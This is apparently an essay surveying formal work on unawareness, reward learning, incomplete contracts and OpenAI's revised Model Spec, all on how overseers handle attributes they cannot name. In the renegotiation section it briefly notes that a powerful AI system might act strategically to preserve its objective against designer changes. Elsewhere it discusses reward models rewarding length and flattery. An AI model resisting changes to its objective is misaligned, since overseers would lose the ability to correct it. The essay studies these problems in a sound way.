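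Explaining the word was even harder. Africa and Holmes asked each model 90 times for the meaning of a word it had learned from reckless advice about extreme sports. Qwen's most frequent answer was "imbalance", though it sometimes gave "risky" or "careless". Gemma's was "understand", and OLMo's was "entity". These models could recognize a concept without being able to describe it. An overseer may therefore end up with a word that sorts answers correctly, and so can be used to score outputs, but be unable to check whether it refers to what they had in mind.

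The choice of examples also matters, because a new word captures whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. For harassment, Africa and Holmes paired toxic replies with polite versions that a language model had written, so the two sides also differed in style. They suspect that their words never separated toxicity from style.

As with comparisons for a rubric, the examples may not show a contrast until some answers have lost the attribute. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, it could have trained a word on the old and new models' answers to the same questions. The word would have covered whatever users missed about the old model, but also every other difference between the two, including many that nobody minded. Users could have helped isolate what they missed by comparing answers that differed in only some of these ways, provided they recognized it when they saw it.

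## Formal models of an agent that does not know what it is missing

An overseer who has no word for an attribute but can pick out good examples of it already has some grasp of it, unlike one who has never thought of it. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists and economists have tried to describe the second overseer's condition mathematically. Their work bears on whether a theory of decisions can include an attribute that the decision maker can't express, and on what the decision maker should do after becoming aware of it.

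### Unawareness and uncertainty

*Unawareness* means not having a possibility in mind. Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) describes it as a lack of conception, and uncertainty as a lack of information. Someone who is uncertain whether a feed is lowering its users' well-being can give the possibility a probability of, say, 0.3, and can commission a survey. Even if they can't settle on a number, they know what they are trying to find out, whereas it hasn't occurred to an unaware person that the feed might be lowering well-being.

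Unawareness also differs from giving something a probability of zero. A person who is certain that well-being won't fall will willingly bet that it won't. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, recalls a test from his earlier work that uses this difference. A person is unaware of an event if their choices ignore both what they would receive if it happened and what they would receive if it didn't. A person who is certain whether the event will happen ignores only one of these.

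### Why one state space is not enough

The standard economic model of knowledge starts from a set Ω of *states*, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An *event* E is the set of states in which some statement, such as "well-being is falling", is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, add a set U(E), the states in which the agent is unaware of E. They impose three axioms:

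- *Plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that it is unaware of E. It may know that it is missing something, but not that the missing thing is E.
- *AU introspection*: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The example given for the first axiom is a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will rule out the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

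Standard models also assume *necessitation*, meaning that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Together with the three axioms, this implies that the agent is never unaware of anything.

1. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of the event U(E).
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), it doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which it knows U(E). So "the agent doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state.
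4. By necessitation, the agent knows this, which contradicts step 2.

U(E) must therefore be empty for every E, so the agent is aware of everything.

Even without necessitation, the model fails if the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Dekel and colleagues prove that such an agent knows nothing at all if it is unaware of even one thing. If they drop both assumptions, they can construct an example in which an agent with some knowledge is unaware of something. But in one state of that example, the agent is aware of a trivial truth and doesn't know it. If they then require an agent to know simple tautologies about whatever it is aware of, such as "if well-being is falling, then it is falling", an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

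Some economists had hoped to represent unawareness as poor reasoning. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt, a dog would bark at a human intruder and a cat would howl at an intruding dog. One night both are silent. Sherlock Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson still thinks that a human, a dog or nobody could have come. Watson doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But Dekel and colleagues show that, in this model, Watson is aware of precisely which event he is unaware of.

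"Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness" traces the difficulty of modeling unawareness to two assumptions: whether an agent knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true, and every state is a complete description in which each statement is either true or false. Together, these assumptions make each state serve as both the analyst's and the agent's description of the world, although an unaware agent's description should leave things out. The paper suggests adding subjective states in which some statements are neither true nor false.

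The list of attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is a complete description of this kind. Hiding the value of well-being from the overseer would make them uncertain about it but wouldn't remove the concept from their mind. However, *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem doesn't establish that single state spaces are this limited in general. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason to think that these spaces fail for more than one of them.

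### Several spaces of differing richness

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the theorem by using several state spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe. Schipper's survey gives the example of a company whose shares are worth $100 each. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower the value by $20, but has never thought of a possible innovation that might raise it by $20. A potential buyer knows about the possible innovation but has never thought of the lawsuit.

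| What the states describe | Number of states | Who reasons in this space |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | 4 | The analyst |
| Lawsuit only | 2 | The owner |
| Innovation only | 2 | The buyer |
| Neither | 1 | The buyer as the owner sees them, and the owner as the buyer sees them |

Every state in a richer space corresponds to one state in each poorer space, found by deleting what the poorer space can't express. Whatever the true state, the owner considers both states of the lawsuit space possible. The model represents the owner's uncertainty about the lawsuit with these two states, and the owner's unawareness of the innovation with a space that can't express it. The owner can still know everything that is true throughout the lawsuit space without contradiction, because that space contains no statements about the innovation.

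Suppose the buyer offers $100 a share. The owner thinks a share is worth at most $100, so selling looks attractive, and the buyer thinks it is worth at least $100, so buying looks attractive too. Each believes the other values the shares at $100, so neither infers from the other's willingness to trade that they have missed something. A company and its users could misread each other in the same way. If users keep opening a feed, the company may conclude only that they are interested, because it has no other explanation to consider.

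A formal theory can represent an attribute outside its agent's vocabulary, but only if the person writing the theory can already describe that attribute. The analyst had to describe the innovation to build the richest space. The model is therefore useful for studying someone else's blind spot, or one's own in retrospect, but an overseer can't use it to write down what they are missing today.

### Reverse Bayesianism

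An overseer who discovers a new possibility has to fit it into their existing beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating only covers new information that rules out some of the possibilities a person already had in mind. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for *awareness growth*, the addition of a possibility the person had not conceived of. Under this rule, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same.

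Suppose an overseer thinks that an evening with the feed leaves a user either satisfied, with probability 0.6, or bored, with probability 0.4. Then it occurs to the overseer that the user might end up lonely, and they give this a probability of 0.2. The old outcomes now share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Satisfaction is still one and a half times as likely as boredom. If the overseer later rules out loneliness, ordinary updating divides both probabilities by 0.8 and returns them to 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the rule's name.

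Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choices. They assume that the person maximizes expected utility at each level of awareness, and they link the levels with two more axioms. One is that a discovery doesn't change how the person ranks gambles over the old outcomes, so the old utilities carry over. The other is that if two options have the same results in all the newly discovered states, the discovery doesn't change how the person ranks them.

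A state in this theory specifies which outcome each available action would lead to, so discovering a new action or outcome enlarges the set of states. Two actions and two outcomes give four states. Adding a third outcome gives nine, including the original four. Adding a third action instead splits each of the original four states in two, giving eight. The rule then preserves the ratios between the original states' total probabilities but doesn't determine how each total is divided between its two halves.

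The theory doesn't supply the probability of the new outcome. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory is just as silent about the probabilities a person starts with. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a decision can depend entirely on the missing number, and also on the new outcome's utility, which the old preferences don't determine either. Suppose satisfaction is worth 10 and boredom 0, so the feed was worth 6 before the discovery. If loneliness has probability p and utility u, the feed is now worth

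6 × (1 − p) + p × u.

If the alternative is a chronological feed worth 5, the overseer should keep the ranked feed only when p × (6 − u) is less than 1. If p is 0.2, u must be above 1. Reverse Bayesianism supplies the 6, but the overseer has to find p and u some other way. Quasi-option value was limited as a reason to wait because it also left those two values unknown.

### When the old proportions should change

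Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept the rule for the restricted cases its defenders have in mind, but deny that rationality requires it in general. They distinguish two ways awareness can grow. Suppose someone wondering what film a cinema will show tonight expects a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Realizing that it could also be a drama is an *expansion*, because it adds a possibility alongside the old ones. Realizing that the language could be easy or hard to follow is a *refinement*, because it divides the old possibilities more finely.

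They object that a discovery can change how a person understands the old possibilities and the relations between them. They therefore prefer to describe awareness growth as replacing the whole space of possibilities. If that is right, there is no general way to separate the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it should leave alone, and the instruction to hold the unaffected beliefs fixed has no clear meaning.

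A numerical example makes the worry concrete. Suppose the filmgoer thinks that French and German are equally likely. Then they realize that films differ in difficulty, and learn that the cinema shows only easy ones. They think that the French films on offer are mostly easy and the German ones mostly hard:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| German | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the hard films ruled out, French has a probability of 0.8 and German 0.2. The ratio has gone from 1:1 to 4:1.

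A defender of the rule can divide this change into two steps. The new distinction left French and German at 0.5 each, and the evidence about the cinema then changed those probabilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) builds a theory on this division. A person first extends their old probabilities to the finer possibilities, then updates on the evidence in the ordinary way. In Piermont's example, a patient gives three diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor explains that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests exclude C2. If the patient splits C evenly, the probabilities become 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A remains twice as likely as B however the patient splits C, because the excluded variant lies entirely within C.

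The cinema case is different because both languages have easy and hard films. Piermont proves that when evidence doesn't fully contain any of the old possibilities, the old probabilities place almost no restriction on the new ones. Different numbers in the table could give French any probability between 0 and 1.

A newly noticed attribute usually divides each of the old possibilities in this way. Satisfied and bored users can both be doing well or badly in the rest of their lives, so evidence that well-being is falling could change an overseer's opinion of the feed in either direction and by any amount. Reverse Bayesianism offers the most guidance when a new possibility is separate from the old ones, which is rarely the case with an unmentioned attribute.

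Others have since modified the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that the person previously thought possible. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Anna Mahtani's counterexamples and argues that a theory must describe how the space of possibilities changes before it can specify how to spread probabilities over the new space.

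### Putting a value on "none of the above"

The overseer in these models never expects another surprise, even after several, but real people often do. They can be *aware of their unawareness*, meaning they believe there are possibilities they haven't thought of and can't describe.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, represent this with one extra outcome, x, defined as "none of the above". They discuss a patient who must choose between two medications. The old one has been in use for long enough that the patient doesn't expect surprises. The new one is more effective but might have side effects that nobody has yet imagined. To put numbers on the choice, let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and give the medications these probabilities:

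| | Success | Failure | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medication | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| New medication | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The old medication is worth 0.7, and the new one is worth 0.8 + 0.1 × u(x), where u(x) is the patient's utility for the unknown. The patient should take the new medication if u(x) is above −1. It is below −1 only if the patient considers an unimagined side effect worse than failure by a larger margin than success is better than failure.

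Karni and Vierø prove that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, those choices reveal a utility u(x) for the unknown, x, and probabilities for encountering it. The utility is higher for people who are excited about the unknown and lower for those who fear it. Nobody can settle a bet that pays "something you have never thought of" if no such thing turns up, so in their theory x can be a prize only in states where a discovery occurs.

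An overseer could use this to justify caution about a new ranking algorithm without naming anything it might harm. The theory allows different actions to carry different risks of surprise. But a single number has to represent the overseer's attitude to every unimagined outcome, from a mild nuisance to a disaster, and that number isn't evidence about what will happen. It also gives an engineer nothing to measure in a ranking. The theory allows the overseer's sense of how much remains unknown to shrink, grow or stay the same after a discovery. Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, whereas learning the structure of DNA raised new questions.

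An older proposal, *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events* (Bordley, 1993), estimates a decision's utility in an unforeseen event from its utility in similar foreseen events. It describes each event by a list of characteristics in order of importance. The decision maker finds the foreseen events that match the unforeseen one on as many of the leading characteristics as possible, and averages the decision's utility across them. For example, suppose the unforeseen event is (1, 0, 0) and the closest foreseen events are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which match it on the first characteristic but not the second. If a decision would be worth 10 and 6 in those two events, its estimated value in the unforeseen one is 8. This is a sensible way to value a new combination of familiar attributes, but it assumes that the list already includes every characteristic that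 matters, so a missing attribute has no effect on the estimate.

The probability of a surprise may be easier to estimate. Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable* borrows a method that statisticians developed for the discovery of new species. Someone who has never seen a particular species can't assign it a probability, but they can still predict how often they will meet a new one. After T observations that have included k different kinds of thing, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

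(α × k + θ) ÷ (T + θ).

Here θ reflects how strongly the person initially expected novelty, and α reflects how much each past novelty makes them expect another. Suppose an overseer has investigated 20 complaints and found five different underlying problems. If α is 0.5 and θ is 1, the probability that the next complaint reveals a sixth problem is 3.5 ÷ 21, or about 0.17. Schipper shows which patterns of choice correspond to such beliefs. The beliefs also satisfy reverse Bayesianism, so discovering a new problem leaves the relative probabilities of the earlier ones unchanged.

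This gives an overseer a principled way to set p, but not u. The method also assumes that the order of observations carries no information, which is reasonable if each observation comes from the same process. But a system under optimization keeps changing the world, so its later failures may be of kinds that early complaints gave no reason to expect. The overseer must also recognize when a complaint is new. If they file every lonely user's complaint under "boredom", k doesn't rise and the formula understates what they are missing.

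### Searching for options nobody has thought of

Other researchers have asked whether an unaware agent can learn to act well. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each and receives rewards. Ordinary learning algorithms for this model assume that the agent knows which actions are available.

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) drops that assumption. Its agent is aware of only some of the actions but knows that there may be others, and it has an *explore* action that sometimes reveals a new one. The chance that exploring succeeds, D(j, t), depends on the number j of actions left to find and the time t the agent has spent searching. Someone looking for the power button on a phone gets closer with every spot they rule out, so D rises with t. D falls with t in a search for a mathematical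 proof if the searcher may become more and more doubtful that one exists.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the discovery probability determines what the agent can achieve. If it is too low, no algorithm can guarantee behaviour close to the best possible. If it is somewhat higher, an algorithm can get there but may need exponentially long, and if it is high enough, the time needed grows only polynomially. The reason for the first result is visible in a small calculation with one action left to find:

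| Chance of finding it on attempt t | Chance of never finding it | Attempts needed to be 99% sure of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every attempt | 0 | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0 | 99 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.5 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the chance of success falls so quickly that even an endless search fails half the time. Knowing that exactly one action is missing, and what reward it would bring, doesn't help. A mathematician may likewise know how valuable a proof would be and still never find it.

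When success is possible, Halpern and colleagues' URMAX algorithm achieves it as efficiently as possible, and it does not need the number of states or actions as input. It adapts an earlier algorithm that encourages the agent to try actions it hasn't tried often enough by treating them as if they gave the highest possible reward.

However, the discovery probability is part of the agent's input, and an overseer looking for an unnamed attribute has little basis for setting it. The model also mainly concerns missing actions. Halpern and colleagues regard unfamiliar states as less of a problem, because an agent that reaches one can apply standard techniques. That holds if the agent can tell that the state is new, but an overseer with no concept of well-being may be unable to tell a lonely user from one who is fine.

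### An expert who reveals missing variables

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, deal with states that look the same to the learner. They describe each state by the values of a set of variables. The learner starts with only some of these variables and can't observe the others until it becomes aware of them, and it also lacks some actions. An expert watches the learner and helps it in three ways.

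- *A better action.* If the learner is doing badly enough, and some time has passed since the last advice, the expert tells it that a different action would have been better in the last step. That action may be one the learner had never heard of.
- *A difference between two states.* Sometimes two pieces of advice seem to conflict. The learner then asks which variable differed between the two occasions, and the expert names one.
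- *A cause of reward.* If no function of the known variables can explain the rewards so far, the learner asks for a further variable that affects the reward.

The second kind of help depends on deliberate ambiguity. Suppose a robot that fetches coffee knows its location but has no concept of rain. The expert tells it once that it should have picked up an umbrella instead of setting off, and another time, in the same place, that it should have done the reverse. Both times the expert refers only to "the last step", because listing every relevant condition would be exhausting for people in a complex task. The two situations look identical to the robot, so the advice seems contradictory. It asks what was different and learns about rain.

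The learner then has to fit the new variable into what it already believes. Innes and Lascarides build on the same idea as reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the learner has two explanations of how one variable depends on others, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. For each explanation, it adds a version that also includes the new variable, and it gives the new versions a tenth of the total probability. The original explanations now have probabilities 0.54 and 0.36, and the extended ones 0.06 and 0.04. The learner also keeps its old estimates of each state's value, in effect assuming that the new variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise.

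Innes and Lascarides prove that the learner's average shortfall from the best possible behaviour eventually settles below the level the expert tolerates, whatever the learner is aware of at the start. The proof assumes that every variable matters to the best policy, meaning that for each variable there are two states that differ only in that variable and in which the best policy takes different actions.

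The method was tested on two standard problems. In the coffee problem, which has six variables and four actions, the robot began with one variable, whether its owner had coffee, and one action, moving. Over 1,000 steps, it found the necessary variables and actions and learned the best policy. A version that reset what it had learned after every discovery also succeeded, but more slowly. The second problem, a factory that shapes, paints and joins parts, has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The learner began with one variable, whether the parts were connected, and four actions. It again learned the best policy within 10,000 steps, and did so faster when it kept its earlier knowledge.

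The experts' tolerance for error affected what the learner discovered. When the expert in the coffee problem accepted larger errors, the robot typically never learned that the umbrella existed, because it was already doing well enough and staying dry added little. This is harmless if the missing variable stays minor, but in the recommender example well-being became important.

Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert teaching the learner knows the true decision problem completely, cooperates and never makes a mistake. They also assume that the expert and learner share a formal language fixed in advance. Only the learner's vocabulary is incomplete, and the expert can answer every question about what the learner lacks. The main limitation for overseers is that they can't fill this role for an attribute they have no concept of, such as well-being. The rewards cause a similar difficulty, because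 the learner receives the true reward at every step, including the part that depends on variables it has never heard of. A system that optimizes a proxy objective gets no such signal about an omitted attribute.

The learner's way of detecting a gap might still be useful when the expert can't name the missing variable. If an overseer prefers one ranking on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, and nothing in the system's variables distinguishes the two days, the system has a reason to ask what was different. The overseer might work it out by comparing the two cases. Bobu and colleagues' robot similarly asks for help when none of its features can explain a push.

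But the contradiction reliably points to a missing variable only because the expert is infallible. People also contradict themselves for other reasons, like the researchers who rated the same idea differently a few weeks apart. A system that treated every inconsistency as a sign of a missing variable would often ask its overseer to explain noise, and an overseer who felt obliged to answer might name differences that never mattered to them. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

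## Judging whole outcomes and leaving gaps to the agent's judgment

Innes and Lascarides' learner asks its expert which variable differed between two situations, and the expert has to name it. Saying which situation was better is much easier. If that judgement reflects everything a person values, an attribute could enter the objective even if nobody has a word for it.

### What a comparison can teach

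Developers already train language models on such judgements. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, set out the usual procedure. A model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score r that predicts the picks. The standard formula puts the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b at

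e<sup>r(a)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>r(a)</sup> + e<sup>r(b)</sup>).

The chance that the person picks a given answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the difference is 0, they are equally likely to pick either answer, and if it is 2, they pick the higher-scoring one 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the person picked.

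Suppose the score is a weighted sum of attributes. Each comparison then changes the weight on an attribute in proportion to

(1 − p) × (amount in the picked answer − amount in the rejected answer).

Now suppose people care about an unnamed attribute with a true weight of 2, and the answers are equally good in every other way. The table shows what the reward model learns from many pairs of answers that either match on the attribute or differ by one unit.

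| Do the answers differ in the attribute? | Does the person perceive it? | Can the reward model represent it? | How often people pick the answer with more of it | Weight learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 88% | 2 |
| No | – | Yes | – | Stays at its starting value |
| Yes | No | Yes | 50% | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 88% | None, or a weight on something else |

So an overseer can use comparisons instead of naming an attribute only in the first row. In the second row, the drinking water problem recurs and every adjustment to the weight is zero.

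The third row is worse, because the data now support a wrong answer. When people can't perceive the attribute, they pick the option with more of it as often as the option with less, and training pushes any positive weight back towards zero. More data only makes this wrong estimate more precise. An engineer who checked whether the attribute varied enough would find that it did, and would reasonably conclude that nobody cared about it. The weight can even end up with the wrong sign, as it probably would in a reward model trained on the ratings from Cheng and colleagues' experiment on flattery.

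In the fourth row, people see the attribute and respond to it, but the reward model can't compute it, so training fits the model to other features that predict people's picks. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 90 percent of pairs. People then pick the longer answer about 80 percent of the time, and the reward model gives length a weight of about 1.4, although nobody cares about length. A system that optimizes this score will write long answers whether or not they have the attribute. Stanczak and colleagues describe much the same failure in language models, which can learn that long answers earn a higher score for helpfulness even when they don't help.

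Even in the first row, learning the weight of a rare attribute takes a lot of data. Estimating the weight of 2 to within about half a unit takes roughly 150 pairs that differ only in that attribute. If only one pair in a hundred does, the developer needs roughly 15,000 comparisons. A developer can choose pairs that vary a neglected feature, as Merker and colleagues' robot does, but only if the system can already compute that feature.

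Judging whole answers catches some of what a list leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the judges who worked without a rubric preferred the model as it was before rubric training. But people can read an answer in a minute, while a feed's effect on well-being takes months to appear. They could compare a month with one ranking to a month with another, which would give them a chance to notice the difference. At two months each, though, 150 clean comparisons would take 25 person-years, and people would have to remember the first month accurately while judging the second.

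### Rewards as contracts

A person can compare only outcomes they have seen or can picture. Economists have long studied agreements about outcomes that nobody can picture yet. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI by treating a reward function as a contract between designer and system. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall far short of this. Even a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't state that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, or that neither party expects delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop.

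People leave things out of contracts because they can't think of everything, because drafting is expensive, or because they can't describe an event in terms a court could verify. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, to fill when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in reward design for each of these reasons, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

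One remedy they borrow from economics is to "sell the firm to the agent". An employee who owns the business has a reason to protect whatever affects its value, including things no employment contract would list. Similarly, designers could reward a system that labels photographs for the whole company's performance as well as for correct labels. Their example is Google's software that labelled Black people as gorillas. A reward that also reflected bad publicity, advertising revenue and the ability to recruit staff would have penalized that mistake, even if no designer had foreseen it.

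This also judges an outcome as a whole, but by how the company fares instead of by what a person prefers. It works for harms that affect the company, but a slow loss of well-being may never do so.

### Describing the future after it has happened

Economists often explained incomplete contracts by saying that future events are hard to foresee and describe. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that this difficulty need not leave the parties worse off. People who can't describe future events may still be able to forecast how much they stand to gain or lose, and with what probability. If so, they can write the contract in terms of those payoffs and add the descriptions later.

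In a simple example, a publisher hires a developer to build a new feature for its feed. Neither can yet say what the feature will be, but both expect it to be worth either 10 or 14 to the publisher and nothing to anyone else. Careful work raises the chance of the higher value from 25 to 75 percent, which adds 2 to the expected value. It costs the developer 1.5, so it is worth doing.

Without a contract, the developer and publisher would bargain after the feature was built. If they split its value evenly, the developer would get only half of the extra 2, which doesn't cover the 1.5, and so wouldn't take the trouble. A contract that paid the developer the full value would fix this, and an upfront fee from the developer could give the publisher a share of the gain. But a court couldn't enforce that contract, because it can't tell what the feature is worth to the publisher.

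The parties can get round this with a mechanism of a kind that John Moore and Rafael Repullo had developed in the 1980s:

1. Once the feature exists, the parties write its description into the contract.
2. The publisher declares its value. If the publisher declares 14, it pays 14 and takes the feature. If it declares 10, the developer can accept 10 or challenge the declaration.
3. After a challenge, the publisher pays a fine of 9 and may buy the feature for 12. If it buys, the developer keeps the fine. If it refuses, the developer keeps the feature and also pays 9, and both fines go to an outsider.

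Suppose the feature is worth 14 but the publisher declares 10, and the developer challenges. The publisher has already lost the fine of 9, so it does best to buy at 12, and ends up with 14 − 12 − 9 = −7. It would have ended up with 0 if it had declared the true value. If the feature really is worth 10, the publisher would refuse to pay 12 and a challenge would cost the developer 9, so the developer accepts the declaration. Both parties can work this out in advance, so the publisher tells the truth, nobody pays a fine, and the developer has a reason to work carefully.

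The parties had every number in this contract at the start and left only the description for later. The publisher never explains why the feature is worth 14, since its willingness to pay 12 is enough evidence. Maskin and Tirole's general argument covers far more complicated dealings, but it relies on the same separation between payoffs, which the parties forecast, and descriptions, which they supply afterwards.

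### What renegotiation does to the argument

Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* and Ilya Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation*, both in the same issue of the *Review of Economic Studies*, show how much depends on the parties keeping to the contract. This dependence is also a weakness of the example. If the publisher refuses to pay 12, the developer is left with a feature that only the publisher can use, so both would gain by ignoring the contract and making a new deal.

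Suppose the publisher and developer would split the value evenly. A publisher that falsely declared 10 would gain 2 by accepting the offer at 12, but it can gain 7 by refusing and buying the feature afterwards for 7. The challenge then fails, so the developer pays the fine of 9, receives 7 from the sale and ends at −2. It would have received 10 by accepting the false declaration. The developer therefore never challenges, the publisher always declares 10, and careful work once again earns nothing extra.

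A cleverer contract might do better in a simple case. But Segal, and Hart and Moore, construct settings where the parties can't rule out renegotiation, and where the best contract's advantage over no contract shrinks towards zero as the number of possible versions of a good grows. With so many versions, each party can claim that the one that suits it is the right one. A contract can deter false claims only by threatening a wasteful outcome, and this threat fails because the parties will always renegotiate to avoid the waste.

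Maskin and Tirole had shown that their result survives renegotiation if the parties dislike risk. They also questioned why people rational enough to forecast all their payoffs should be unable to bind themselves not to renegotiate. That is a good question about the economic models, but it has less force for real companies, which renegotiate all the time.

An overseer may have an easier time than a publisher here, because replacing an AI system's objective doesn't normally require the system's consent. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield caution that a powerful system whose objective differs from its designer's may act strategically to preserve that objective. The designer might then have to "buy it out" by building in a reason for it to accept the change.

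### Not yet nameable and never nameable

The larger obstacle for an overseer is forecasting the payoffs and their odds. The publisher knew that the feature would be worth 10 or 14 and knew the odds. Reverse Bayesianism leaves these two quantities, p and u, open when someone discovers a new possibility, but Maskin and Tirole assume that the parties know them before the discovery. An overseer who has never thought of well-being can still write down a range of payoffs for the feed, but they will base it on what they have thought of, and the real loss may lie far outside it.

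Maskin and Tirole's argument offers some hope for an attribute that an overseer cannot yet name. The overseer might expect a new ranking to have side effects worth between −5 and 5, agree in advance how to respond to each level, and describe the effects later. Such an agreement with the mining companies could have helped the residents of the Upper Hunter, who could tell that something was badly wrong before Albrecht coined "solastalgia". Naming the harm afterwards could have settled what the companies owed, but it would not have restored the valley.

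If an attribute is *never nameable*, the parties have nothing to write down at the first step of the mechanism. A court can't order a company to restore something that nobody can distinguish from its absence. The parties can sometimes point to an example instead of describing the attribute. When users wanted GPT-4o back, "the model we used last month" would have been precise enough for any contract. But restoring that model would also have restored its other attributes, including its flattery.

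### Terms nobody wrote

Most people who sign incomplete contracts rely on unwritten obligations, which lawyers call *implied terms*, rather than on anything like Maskin and Tirole's mechanism. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot that moves boxes across a room. The robot learned its route in an empty room, but once it is in service, a vase of water is in the way. If its reward covers only boxes, it knocks the vase over. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean a deduction from the fee, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

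In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal, the robot would need the mover's ability to predict how the community will judge an action in its context, and would count predicted condemnation against the action. They don't propose giving it a list of norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right answer about the vase varies too much. If the boxes contain medical supplies for trauma patients, nobody would care about the vase. But the vase might be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

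They give no formula, but a simple one shows how the proposal would work:

value of an action = stated reward − (probability of condemnation × its cost).

Suppose the designer's objective never mentions vases. It gives the robot 10 for the direct route and 6 for the detour, and subtracts 20 for condemnation by the community. On an ordinary day, the community would condemn breaking the vase with probability 0.95, so the direct route is worth 10 − 19 = −9 and the robot takes the detour. In the medical emergency, the probability is 0.05, so the direct route is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the robot takes it.

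This differs from learning one person's preferences because the robot has to predict how a group will react, so what the overseer can name matters less. If the people who use a feed already condemn something its owner has never considered, a system that predicts their reactions well can take it into account before the owner has a word for it.

In 2018 this was a research agenda. Language models have since made part of it practical, because they learn from text in which people praise and condemn each other's conduct. The models still make mistakes that a local person wouldn't. Stanczak and colleagues describe one that suggests an evening in a bar to someone in a place that prohibits alcohol. They also worry about models that learn their norms from outdated text.

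### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI now relies openly on this kind of judgement. On 29 October 2026, it rebuilt its Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, around five values. The models should follow people's intentions, keep harm low, be honest and open about what they do, help people decide things for themselves, and take care over their work and those it affects. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's values in order to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

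The revision also includes a default of following relevant social norms, which brings it close to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists it among the additions, along with fuller guidance on controlling side effects and using context to work out what people intend. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

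A system can also fill gaps wrongly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against two opposite mistakes. A model that obeys only the letter of its instructions is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. As a compromise, OpenAI lets the model raise a consideration the user has overlooked, such as the chance that they will regret an angry email, and then leave the decision to them.

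This is a sensible limit on a system's power, but it brings back part of the naming problem. A model that predicts its user would mind losing something has to describe it to the user. If neither has a word for it, the model can perhaps show an example, and the user has to recognize the loss from that.

Mowshowitz considers the new document close to the old one in substance but has several complaints. In many of the new examples, every consideration supports the same answer, so they teach little about hard cases. OpenAI has also moved the rules on controlling side effects from a level that only OpenAI can change to one that users can explicitly override. This may make little practical difference, but side effects are the most likely way for an unnamed attribute to be harmed, and a user who has no concept of the attribute won't know what protection they are giving up.

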